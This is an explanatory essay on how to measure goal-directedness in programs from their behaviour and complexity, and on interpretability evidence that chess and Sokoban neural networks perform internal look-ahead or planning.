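To avoid choosing a short list, Orseau and colleagues consider allowing every rule that a computer program can express. A rule whose program is *L* bits long would have a prior probability of 2^−*L*, so each extra bit halves it. But "plan the best way to the blue balloon" is also a program. An observer can therefore describe any agent as a device by adding a general planning program to its goal, which adds the same number of bits however long the observer watches. With enough behaviour, those extra bits hardly matter, and the agent and device hypotheses can predict equally well.

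### Repaying the length of a description

The two hash programs show why it helps to compare a goal with a program as well as with random behaviour. Suppose the mining loop's objective, including the hash function, takes 10,000 bits to write down. The objective predicts 20 bits of the result for each header, so after 500 headers it has predicted as many bits as it took to write down.

Now suppose the hash chain has the objective "output the millionfold hash of the input", which also takes 10,000 bits to write down. Unlike a goal that names a single output, this objective covers every input. It predicts all 256 bits of each output, so after 40 inputs it has saved more bits than it takes to write down (10,240, compared with 9,984 after 39). Compared with random behaviour, the hash chain therefore seems to have a goal, and the evidence for it builds up faster than for the mining loop.

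Attributing an objective to the hash chain gives a shorter description of its output than random guessing does, but not a shorter one than the plain program. The program's code also predicts all 256 bits, and the objective has to contain nearly all of that code to specify which number to output. Adding that the system wants to output this number makes the description slightly longer and predicts nothing new.

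This comparison also counts against the mining loop. Its code contains the hash function and the test, as the objective does, plus a few instructions for counting upwards. Suppose these instructions take another 100 bits. If nonces have 32 bits, the code predicts the exact nonce and so saves 32 bits per header, while the objective saves 20. After nine headers, the 12-bit difference per header adds up to more than the extra 100 bits, and from then on the code is the better description.

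The goal description compares better with a miner's code if the observer doesn't know the order in which the miner tries nonces. If the miner starts at a random nonce each time, its code, like the goal description, doesn't determine which passing nonce it will return, and saves only about 20 bits per header. The goal description is then shorter by the length of the search instructions, but this difference doesn't grow with more headers. Length alone can therefore give a goal only a small, fixed advantage over a program that searches for it.

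### The cost of computing an answer

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of AI alignment, met the same problem when she tried to define goal-directed intelligence from behaviour alone. She noticed that "the best policy for this utility function and these beliefs" fully describes a policy and is hardly longer than a description of the utility function and the beliefs. She therefore counted the computation a policy needs as well as the length of its description.

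In her definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there are a utility function *U* and beliefs ζ for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + *g*.

C is a weighted sum of a program's length, the memory needed to prepare and run it, and the logarithms of the times that preparing and running it take. Because of the logarithms, searching through 2^*n* candidates adds about as much to C as storing an *n*-bit answer. D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far the beliefs are from a default that favours simple worlds, so nobody can hide a complicated policy inside strange beliefs. Roughly, a system has a high score if C is much higher for achieving its goal than for stating the goal and evaluating the results.

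This separates the two hash programs. Suppose that each doubling of the computing time counts as much as one extra bit of code, and ignore the other factors. Evaluating a nonce takes one hash, while finding one that passes takes about 2^20, so the mining loop scores about 20 bits. Checking whether a number is the millionfold hash of an input takes a million hashes, the same as producing it, so the hash chain scores about 0 for this objective.

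The definition also gives a sensible result when the mining loop runs on only one header. The program `return 813204` does equally well, needs no hash function and is far shorter than a description of the objective. Since the definition covers every policy that does as well, the mining loop's unnecessary search does not count in its favour.

A harder case is the program that finds a square root in modular arithmetic by raising a number to a fixed power. For a prime with 2,048 bits, this takes over 2,000 multiplications, but checking the answer takes only one. Unless there is a much faster method, the program scores about 11 bits, although it never compares candidates. Kosoy's measure therefore detects a gap between the work needed to find an answer and the work needed to check it. Someone who thinks an objective requires selection will see this as a mistake, while someone interested only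 in behaviour can accept it, because the program reliably solves a difficult problem whose answer is easy to check.

A commenter pointed out that any policy can be written as the maximiser of a contrived reward, with only a few extra lines of code. Kosoy replied that such a reward is about as complex as the policy itself, which gives a score of about 0. A policy scores highly only if a much simpler utility function also justifies it.

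Kosoy later found that she could define a version that ignores computing resources. The mining loop would score close to 0 on that version, because a short program can find a passing nonce by trying every one. No computable policy can get a perfect score on it. The version that counts computing resources is more useful for comparing ordinary programs, though its results depend on how much weight each resource gets and may also depend on unproven assumptions, such as that SHA-256 has no shortcut.

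### A maximiser, a minimiser and a rule-follower

Even if a measure shows that a system has a goal, it may not show which one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain a policy as the combination of a reward function *R*, which represents what the system wants, and a planner, which turns *R* into behaviour. The planner doesn't have to be rational, since people often act in ways that don't get them what they want.

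Many pairs then produce the same policy. For the mining loop, three of them are:

- a planner that maximises its reward, with a reward of 1 for a nonce that passes and 0 for any other (and a habit of taking the smallest when several pass)
- a planner that *minimises* its reward, with a reward of −1 for a nonce that passes and 0 for any other (and the same habit)
- a planner that ignores its reward and counts upwards until a nonce passes, with a reward that is always 0

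All three return the same nonce for every header, so no further observation of the loop's outputs can show which is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits a given policy can't be relied on to find the right pair. The shortest program that describes a fitting pair also provides a way to compute the policy, which is to run the planner on the reward. A few more instructions can turn the policy into a maximiser that gets a reward for doing what the policy does, a minimiser with the negative of that reward, or a rule-follower with no reward. Each of these pairs can therefore be described by a program at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest one. An accurate account of a person's desires and biases is probably longer, because it contains information that the person's behaviour alone does not.

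The choice matters if someone wants to use the reward for another purpose. Suppose an engineer gives the reward to a faster machine that always maximises it. With the first reward, the machine would look for nonces that pass. With the second, it would look for nonces that fail, and with the third, every nonce would score the same.

MEG isn't meant to solve this problem, since it gives a maximiser and a minimiser the same score. Kosoy's definition excludes the minimiser by counting only policies that do *well* on a utility function, and it gives the rule-follower no credit because every policy does equally well when the reward is always 0. Both exclusions come from the definition, not the system's behaviour.

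Kosoy conjectured, against Armstrong's view, that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs, though she later thought her formal version was false. A commenter noted that two different utility functions can have the same best policy. Kosoy answered that one doesn't always need to know the true utility function. For example, if a system does the best it can with little computing power, it might be enough to work out what the system would do with more. This is a more modest aim than identifying what the system wants, but it would be enough to build a better miner.

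### Goals and beliefs for any machine

An observer who can choose a system's beliefs as well as its goal has even more freedom. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, study systems that receive an input and return an action at each step, possibly at random. An observer describes such a system by imagining an environment for it and deciding which events in that environment count as success. The description fits if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once. The imagined environment represents what the system believes, so it doesn't have to resemble the real one.

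Every system has a description of this type. For instance, if success is impossible in the imagined environment, all behaviours are equally good, so the description fits any system. McGregor and colleagues therefore also ask when a description *specifies* a system, meaning that the system's behaviour is the only optimal one under that description. They prove that a system can be specified in this way if and only if it is deterministic.

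In one half of the proof, the observer can attribute to any deterministic system the belief that a single departure from its actual behaviour would permanently remove every chance of success. For the hash chain, this is the belief that it must return exactly the millionth link or fail for ever. The other half concerns systems that behave randomly. Random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, so if no behaviour does better than the mixture, each deterministic behaviour in it must do equally well, and the random behaviour is not the only best one.

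By this standard, the hash chain has a goal-and-belief description that specifies it, but the mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time does not. The standard therefore doesn't measure how natural it is to attribute a goal. McGregor and colleagues see their theorem as a challenge to methods like that of Orseau and colleagues, because it shows that no type of behaviour is unique to agents.

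Such methods can still be useful despite this challenge. Orseau and colleagues accept that every system can be described as an agent or as a device, but ask which description gives the observed behaviour a higher probability. The theorem rules out only methods that rely on the existence of a description. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank descriptions, and suspect that a ranking would have to account for limits on a system's memory or computing power. Kosoy's costs are one attempt to do this.

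Their framework places some limits on how the attributed beliefs change. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. It has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step and entering room X, and otherwise it fails and enters room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. Action A succeeds in X, and action B succeeds in Y. The system is probably in X, but if so it has already succeeded and a second success adds nothing. It should therefore choose B, as if it were certainly in Y. An observer who looked only at its second action might conclude that it was wrong about where it was, even though it chose correctly for its goal.

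### Objections to measuring goals

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because we are free to choose our descriptions. They begin with cases in which pursuing a goal looks the same as behaving randomly. In one, the mouse is looking for cheese but there is none in the grid. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

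In both cases, MEG gives every behaviour a score of 0 if the goal is to reach the cheese or the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard recognise that MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about goals a system can't affect may cover such cases, but they object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours tie. This doesn't seem a serious problem, because if nothing the mouse does can affect the outcome, its movements provide no evidence about what it wants, and a score of 0 reflects this. The mouse might still want cheese, and an observer could find out by putting some in the grid.

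Their objection about how precisely to state a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Further tests, such as offering the mouse another food, can distinguish some of these goals. But each test leaves more specific goals to consider, and observers have to decide when to stop. The mining loop has the same problem. It scores 20 bits for the goal of finding a passing nonce and 32 for the goal of finding the smallest one, even though its owner doesn't care about finding the smallest.

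Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and this depends on what each expects the other to do. MEG doesn't capture this situation because it treats everything outside the system as an environment with fixed probabilities. Methods from game theory can, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits where people can use the measure in practice, though a quantity may still exist even if calculating it takes a lot of computation.

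They are equally sceptical of looking for goals inside a system. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse may learn to find cheese but be aware only of looking for something yellow.

To test the internal approach, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Neither kind of classifier did better than chance. The researchers conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, because so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

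The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The paper admits that the failure may be due to the type of classifier it used. The method it criticises also reads a network's internal activity while the network runs, whereas the paper's classifier saw only weights. Even if the weights look alike to a classifier, someone could test each network on examples from both tasks and see where it makes fewer mistakes. The result shows that one way of reading goals from weights doesn't work, which is a useful warning to anyone who expects to find a goal stored in one recognisable form.

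Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents, without first defining the systems' goals. They are also open to using the existing measures as practical tools, as long as people state the assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues already say something close to this about MEG. They interpret it as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a system's goals, so a low score may only mean that the observer chose the wrong variables.

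But a measurement can depend on a choice without being arbitrary. Two observers who use the same four balloons, the same 24 situations and the same prior probabilities will calculate the same odds that the triangle is an agent. They would have to change those assumptions to make a triangle that runs in circles look like one heading for a balloon, and anyone who disagrees with the result can see which assumption to dispute.

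## Game-playing programs with and without search

Measuring a system's goals from its behaviour does not establish how it chooses its actions. Chess is useful for studying this because some strong chess programs use a hand-written search, while others choose moves without one.

### A search that anyone can find in the code

A conventional chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. It then scores the final positions with an evaluation function, which might count 9 points for a queen and 1 for a pawn. It rates each move on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that leaves the program with the lowest score.

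Suppose move A allows two replies, which lead to scores of 0 and +1, so A is worth 0. If the first reply to move B leads to −5, the program can ignore the other replies to B, because B is worth at most −5 and A is better. This is called alpha-beta pruning. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17, then the strongest chess engine, as a combination of such search techniques and an evaluation function, which now includes a small neural network.

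A game-playing program that searches through candidate moves and compares them by an explicit score fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. It can also be retargeted. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, including the score for checkmate, the program uses the same search to look for ways to lose.

### The queen that comes out early

In *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1978), Daniel Dennett recalled hearing the designer of one chess program criticise a rival program for thinking that it should get its queen out early. He considered this description true and useful, since it helps an opponent predict what the program will do. But none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "get the queen out early".

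Suppose an evaluation function gives a small bonus for each move available to a piece. After both sides have advanced their king's pawn two squares, White's queen has 4 moves. On h5 it would have 13. The program will therefore often move its queen early, although the bonus applies to every piece and is not specific to the opening.

The program does tend to move its queen early, but it doesn't compare moves by that standard. If its search shows that an early queen move loses the queen, it plays something else. A goal can describe a program's behaviour well without being represented in the program, so playing as if it looked several moves ahead is not enough to show that a program does so.

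### Grandmaster chess in a fixed number of steps

A neural network can play chess without a programmed search. It converts a position into numbers, passes them through a fixed number of layers, and produces a score for a move. Each layer does the same amount of arithmetic whether the position is a simple endgame or a complicated attack. In this literal sense, the network is a fixed-loop program like the hash chain.

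In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well such a network could imitate a search. They used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, allowing 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and 16 layers.

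This network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network had not simply memorised the answers.

The complete player contains a short search, but outside the network. Ordinary code runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. The code selects among candidates by score, as program C does when it returns the best of a million nonces. "Without search" means only that no written code examines the positions that could follow.

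Ruoss and colleagues also used Stockfish to help the network in its games on Lichess. The network gave a win in three moves and a win in five the same top score, so it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, the program therefore used Stockfish to confirm this and played the one Stockfish rated highest.

An internal search would have to compare possible continuations inside the network. The results do not show whether this happens, because a very good set of rules for judging positions could also produce them. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. The network with 2 layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, the one with 4 layers 40.5%, 8 layers 79.5%, 16 layers 81.3% and 32 layers 79.5%. More layers would help a search, which needs successive steps, but they would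 also help complicated pattern recognition.

### Signs of look-ahead in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internal workings of the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that normally combines a network with a hand-coded search. They used the network without the search. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal numbers, or activations, for each of the 64 squares.

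Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In their example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

If the network represents the rook move before choosing the knight move, the activations for h4, the rook's destination, should affect its choice. To test this, the researchers ran the network on a slightly changed version of the position and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original. In layer 10, copying the activations for the third move's destination reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the square that had changed, the most influential other square had less than a third of this effect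 on the log odds.

They also found a component that passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting one number in it to 0, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, would have lowered a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier predicted the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, but with only 15% accuracy from those of an untrained copy.

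A rule of thumb might explain part of this. A network could learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach the h-file, and h4 would matter to that rule too. This explanation is less likely because the network also uses components for rook moves to work out what a rook on h4 would do. But a search would compare several candidate lines rather than follow one, and Jenner and colleagues state that they did not test whether the network does this.

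Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers more than one sequence of moves. How much it looks ahead depends strongly on the position, as one would expect if look-ahead were only one of several methods it can use.

### What a fixed number of steps allows

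Program C shows that a search can fit into a fixed number of steps. A chess program could do the same by always searching three moves ahead. With 30 legal moves at each turn, this gives 30³, or 27,000, final positions. A network could evaluate many of them in parallel in one layer and compare the results in later layers.

The fixed number of steps limits how far the search can go. A conventional program can use extra time to look deeper into a difficult position, but a single pass through a network ends after the last layer. Leela's network has 109 million parameters and uses each at most about once per square, so a pass takes roughly 7 billion multiplications. There are about 22 billion sequences of seven moves if each turn offers 30 choices. If Cruz is right about the seven moves, and he counts moves as Jenner and colleagues do, the network must leave out nearly all of these sequences.

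A network that keeps a memory between moves can also overcome the limit. It still does a fixed amount of computing at each move, but it can continue an unfinished plan at the next one.

### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

A conventional program plays the move that its search rates highest. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that Leela's network often doesn't play the solution that its look-ahead supports. They passed the activations after each layer straight to the output stage, skipping the remaining layers, to see which move the network would have chosen at that point.

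In many puzzles, the network ranked the right move first in a middle layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The third move's destination again had an unusually large effect, and classifiers could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one puzzle with a forced checkmate, the right move had a final probability of 5.8%. Cutting the connection from the third move's destination to the first's lowered this to 1.0%, so the look-ahead still affected the output, but not enough to make the network choose the right move.

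Most forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The last layers also favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues therefore shifted the activations in layer 13 to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This experiment is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change also solved 34.4% of those it had not solved in any layer. Aggressive moves often solve puzzles, so making the network more aggressive can help even when it has not already found the answer. The main evidence that it had found many of the forgotten solutions comes from the tests for look-ahead.

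The network's estimate of who is winning also supports this case. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the estimate was more favourable after the right move than after the move the network chose. What training rewarded does not explain the failures either. Training teaches the network to match the results of a written search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the search went to the right move.

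This is awkward for a definition that depends only on whether a system contains a search. Leela's look-ahead does affect the output, unlike the unused objective in the square root program, but it competes with learned habits of safe play. Someone who knew that the network contained look-ahead could therefore still predict the wrong move. Rules of thumb cannot easily explain the signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, but they best explain why the network plays a different move.

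### Separate pathways for rival moves

If the network searches among moves, it should have some way of evaluating each one. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such evaluations in a newer version of Leela. They approximated the network's layers with a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many have a recognisable meaning, such as "a square that the opponent's rook defends". They switched features off one by one to find the 100 that most affected each of the network's two top-ranked moves.

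Of all the features in the two sets, only 7.05% on average were in both. The overlap fell to 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move and rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, switching off a feature had a large effect on later features for the same move (67.1% on average) but hardly any on those for the other move (1.8%).

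We would expect this pattern if the network evaluated candidate moves side by side and compared them at the end, but separate rules of thumb, each supporting a different move, would also produce it. The network's design encourages the pattern too, because the final stage calculates each move's score only from the activations for the squares where the move starts and ends. Lin and colleagues connect their results with this design.

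One example shows how much the network can differ from an exhaustive search. White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and another capture 35.8%. Removing one of White's own pawns, which seemed unrelated to the checkmate, raised the probability of the winning move to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects that pawn had nearly the same effect. A program that tried every legal move and tested for checkmate would have found the win with or without the pawn.

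### Planning how to push boxes

Clearer evidence of an internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without being given a simulator of the game to plan with.

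The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It keeps its activations from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues count the network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

To look for plans, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's activations for each square. One predicted whether a box would later leave the square, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next enter the square. Both did far better than similar classifiers trained only on the board, so most of the information must have come from the network's own processing. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

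The arrows also showed that the network extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, working on several at once. In some levels it first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Computer scientists call a hand-written algorithm of this type a parallel bidirectional search.

Bush and colleagues then changed the network's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations to represent the long route. The network solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, when they altered the player's planned path, and in 56% to 81% when they altered a box's. Random changes of the same size succeeded at most about a third of the time.

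When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the network had 15 more passes through its layers, and its plans became more accurate. A fixed habit such as "push each box towards the nearest target" would explain many good moves, but not why waiting improves the plan. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had already found that a similar network walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more computing time. That network's plans predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead.

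The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less complete than the evidence that it has them and acts on them. It consists mostly of examples in which the network replaced a bad route, without a count of how often this happens. The experiments changed the network's route but not its goal, so they show that the plan controls the moves, not that a similarly small change could give the network a different objective.

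### How the network builds its plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. The researchers found that 59 of these channels store paths. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right.

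When the researchers stopped the 59 path channels from keeping information between steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Part of the difference is due to the larger number of path channels, but doing this to a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

The network builds its paths with a few local rules:

- Boxes and targets start short pieces of path on the squares next to them.
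- Each piece grows by a square or so at a time, usually straight on and sometimes round a corner.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase its last steps, so that another path can replace it.
- If two directions compete on the same square, the one with the higher number suppresses the other.

The researchers tested the last rule in a level with two equally good routes. The network normally dropped one route within two steps, but it kept both active when they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels. They also used the second rule to help the network with larger puzzles. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle after they multiplied the weights of the connections that extend paths by 1.4.

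Taufeeque and colleagues claim that this network settles whether a trained network can itself become an optimiser of the type Hubinger and colleagues described. The search part of the claim is convincing, because the network produces candidate routes, removes those that fail and selects among the rest before it moves. The researchers also found the same main components in four other networks they trained separately.

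It is less clear that the network explicitly represents its objective. Targets add positive numbers to a path and obstacles add negative ones, and Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to a scoring function. But training also deducted 0.1 points for every step, and the path channels contain no measure of a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because both routes grow at the same speed and the shorter one connects first. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

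A hand-written program can find short routes in the same way. It could mark the exit of a maze, then all the squares next to the exit, then all the squares next to those, and so on until it reaches the player. The first route it finds is the shortest, although the program never measures or compares route lengths. Whether finding a short route is part of the program's objective is as unclear as whether finding a small nonce is part of the mining loop's.

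The Sokoban network also shows that a search can be built from simple rules. "Extend the path unless there is a wall" is a simple rule, and so is each step of the maze program. The network uses this rule to search because it applies it repeatedly to moves it has not yet made, and the results determine which route it follows. A stored set of rules that went straight from the board to the next move would skip this intermediate stage.

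### Selected behaviour and predicted results

A network may play well because training kept whatever worked, or because it predicts what its moves will lead to. The forum post *Optimisation* calls these selective and predictive optimisation. Bacteria become resistant to a drug by selection, since those that happen to survive it multiply, while a hacker breaks into a secure system by predicting what will work. The post classes training a network on Atari games as selective and searching through possible continuations in Connect Four as predictive.

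The post warns that people who miss the role of selection may expect selected behaviour to keep serving its apparent goal in new situations, or assume that somebody intended the result. They may also underestimate how much computing went into it. For example, the player built by Ruoss and colleagues chooses a move after a few passes through a network, but that network was trained on the results of thousands of days of Stockfish searches.

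That player doesn't fit neatly into either category. Training selected the network for matching Stockfish's estimates, but each estimate predicts the game's result, and the player chooses its move by comparing these predictions, even if the network never represents a future position. The Sokoban network is predictive in a stronger sense, because it represents the steps by which a box will reach its target. Trial-and-error training selected a network that makes such predictions, the possibility that concerned Hubinger and colleagues.

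Leela combines both types. Its training games come from a search that uses an earlier network to predict results, and training then selects a new network that matches the search's choices. For this reason, the post calls AlphaZero, which Leela is modelled on, a "weird mix". The forgotten puzzles suggest that both types also operate inside the finished network. Look-ahead supports the sacrifice, while a preference for safety, which presumably worked well in ordinary games, favours the quiet move.

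A commenter on the post doubted that training by gradient descent is selection, because it adjusts one network instead of choosing from a population. Another replied that each adjustment can be seen as a choice among all the small changes training could make. Several readers suggested that prediction, by contrast, is often selection inside a system, since a planner generates possibilities and keeps the best.

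If they are right, the two types differ mainly in where the failures happen. A selective process has to try a bad move in a real game before it can learn to avoid that move, unless a teacher such as Stockfish has already worked out the result. The Sokoban network can plan a route that runs into a wall, discard it and find another before it pushes a box.
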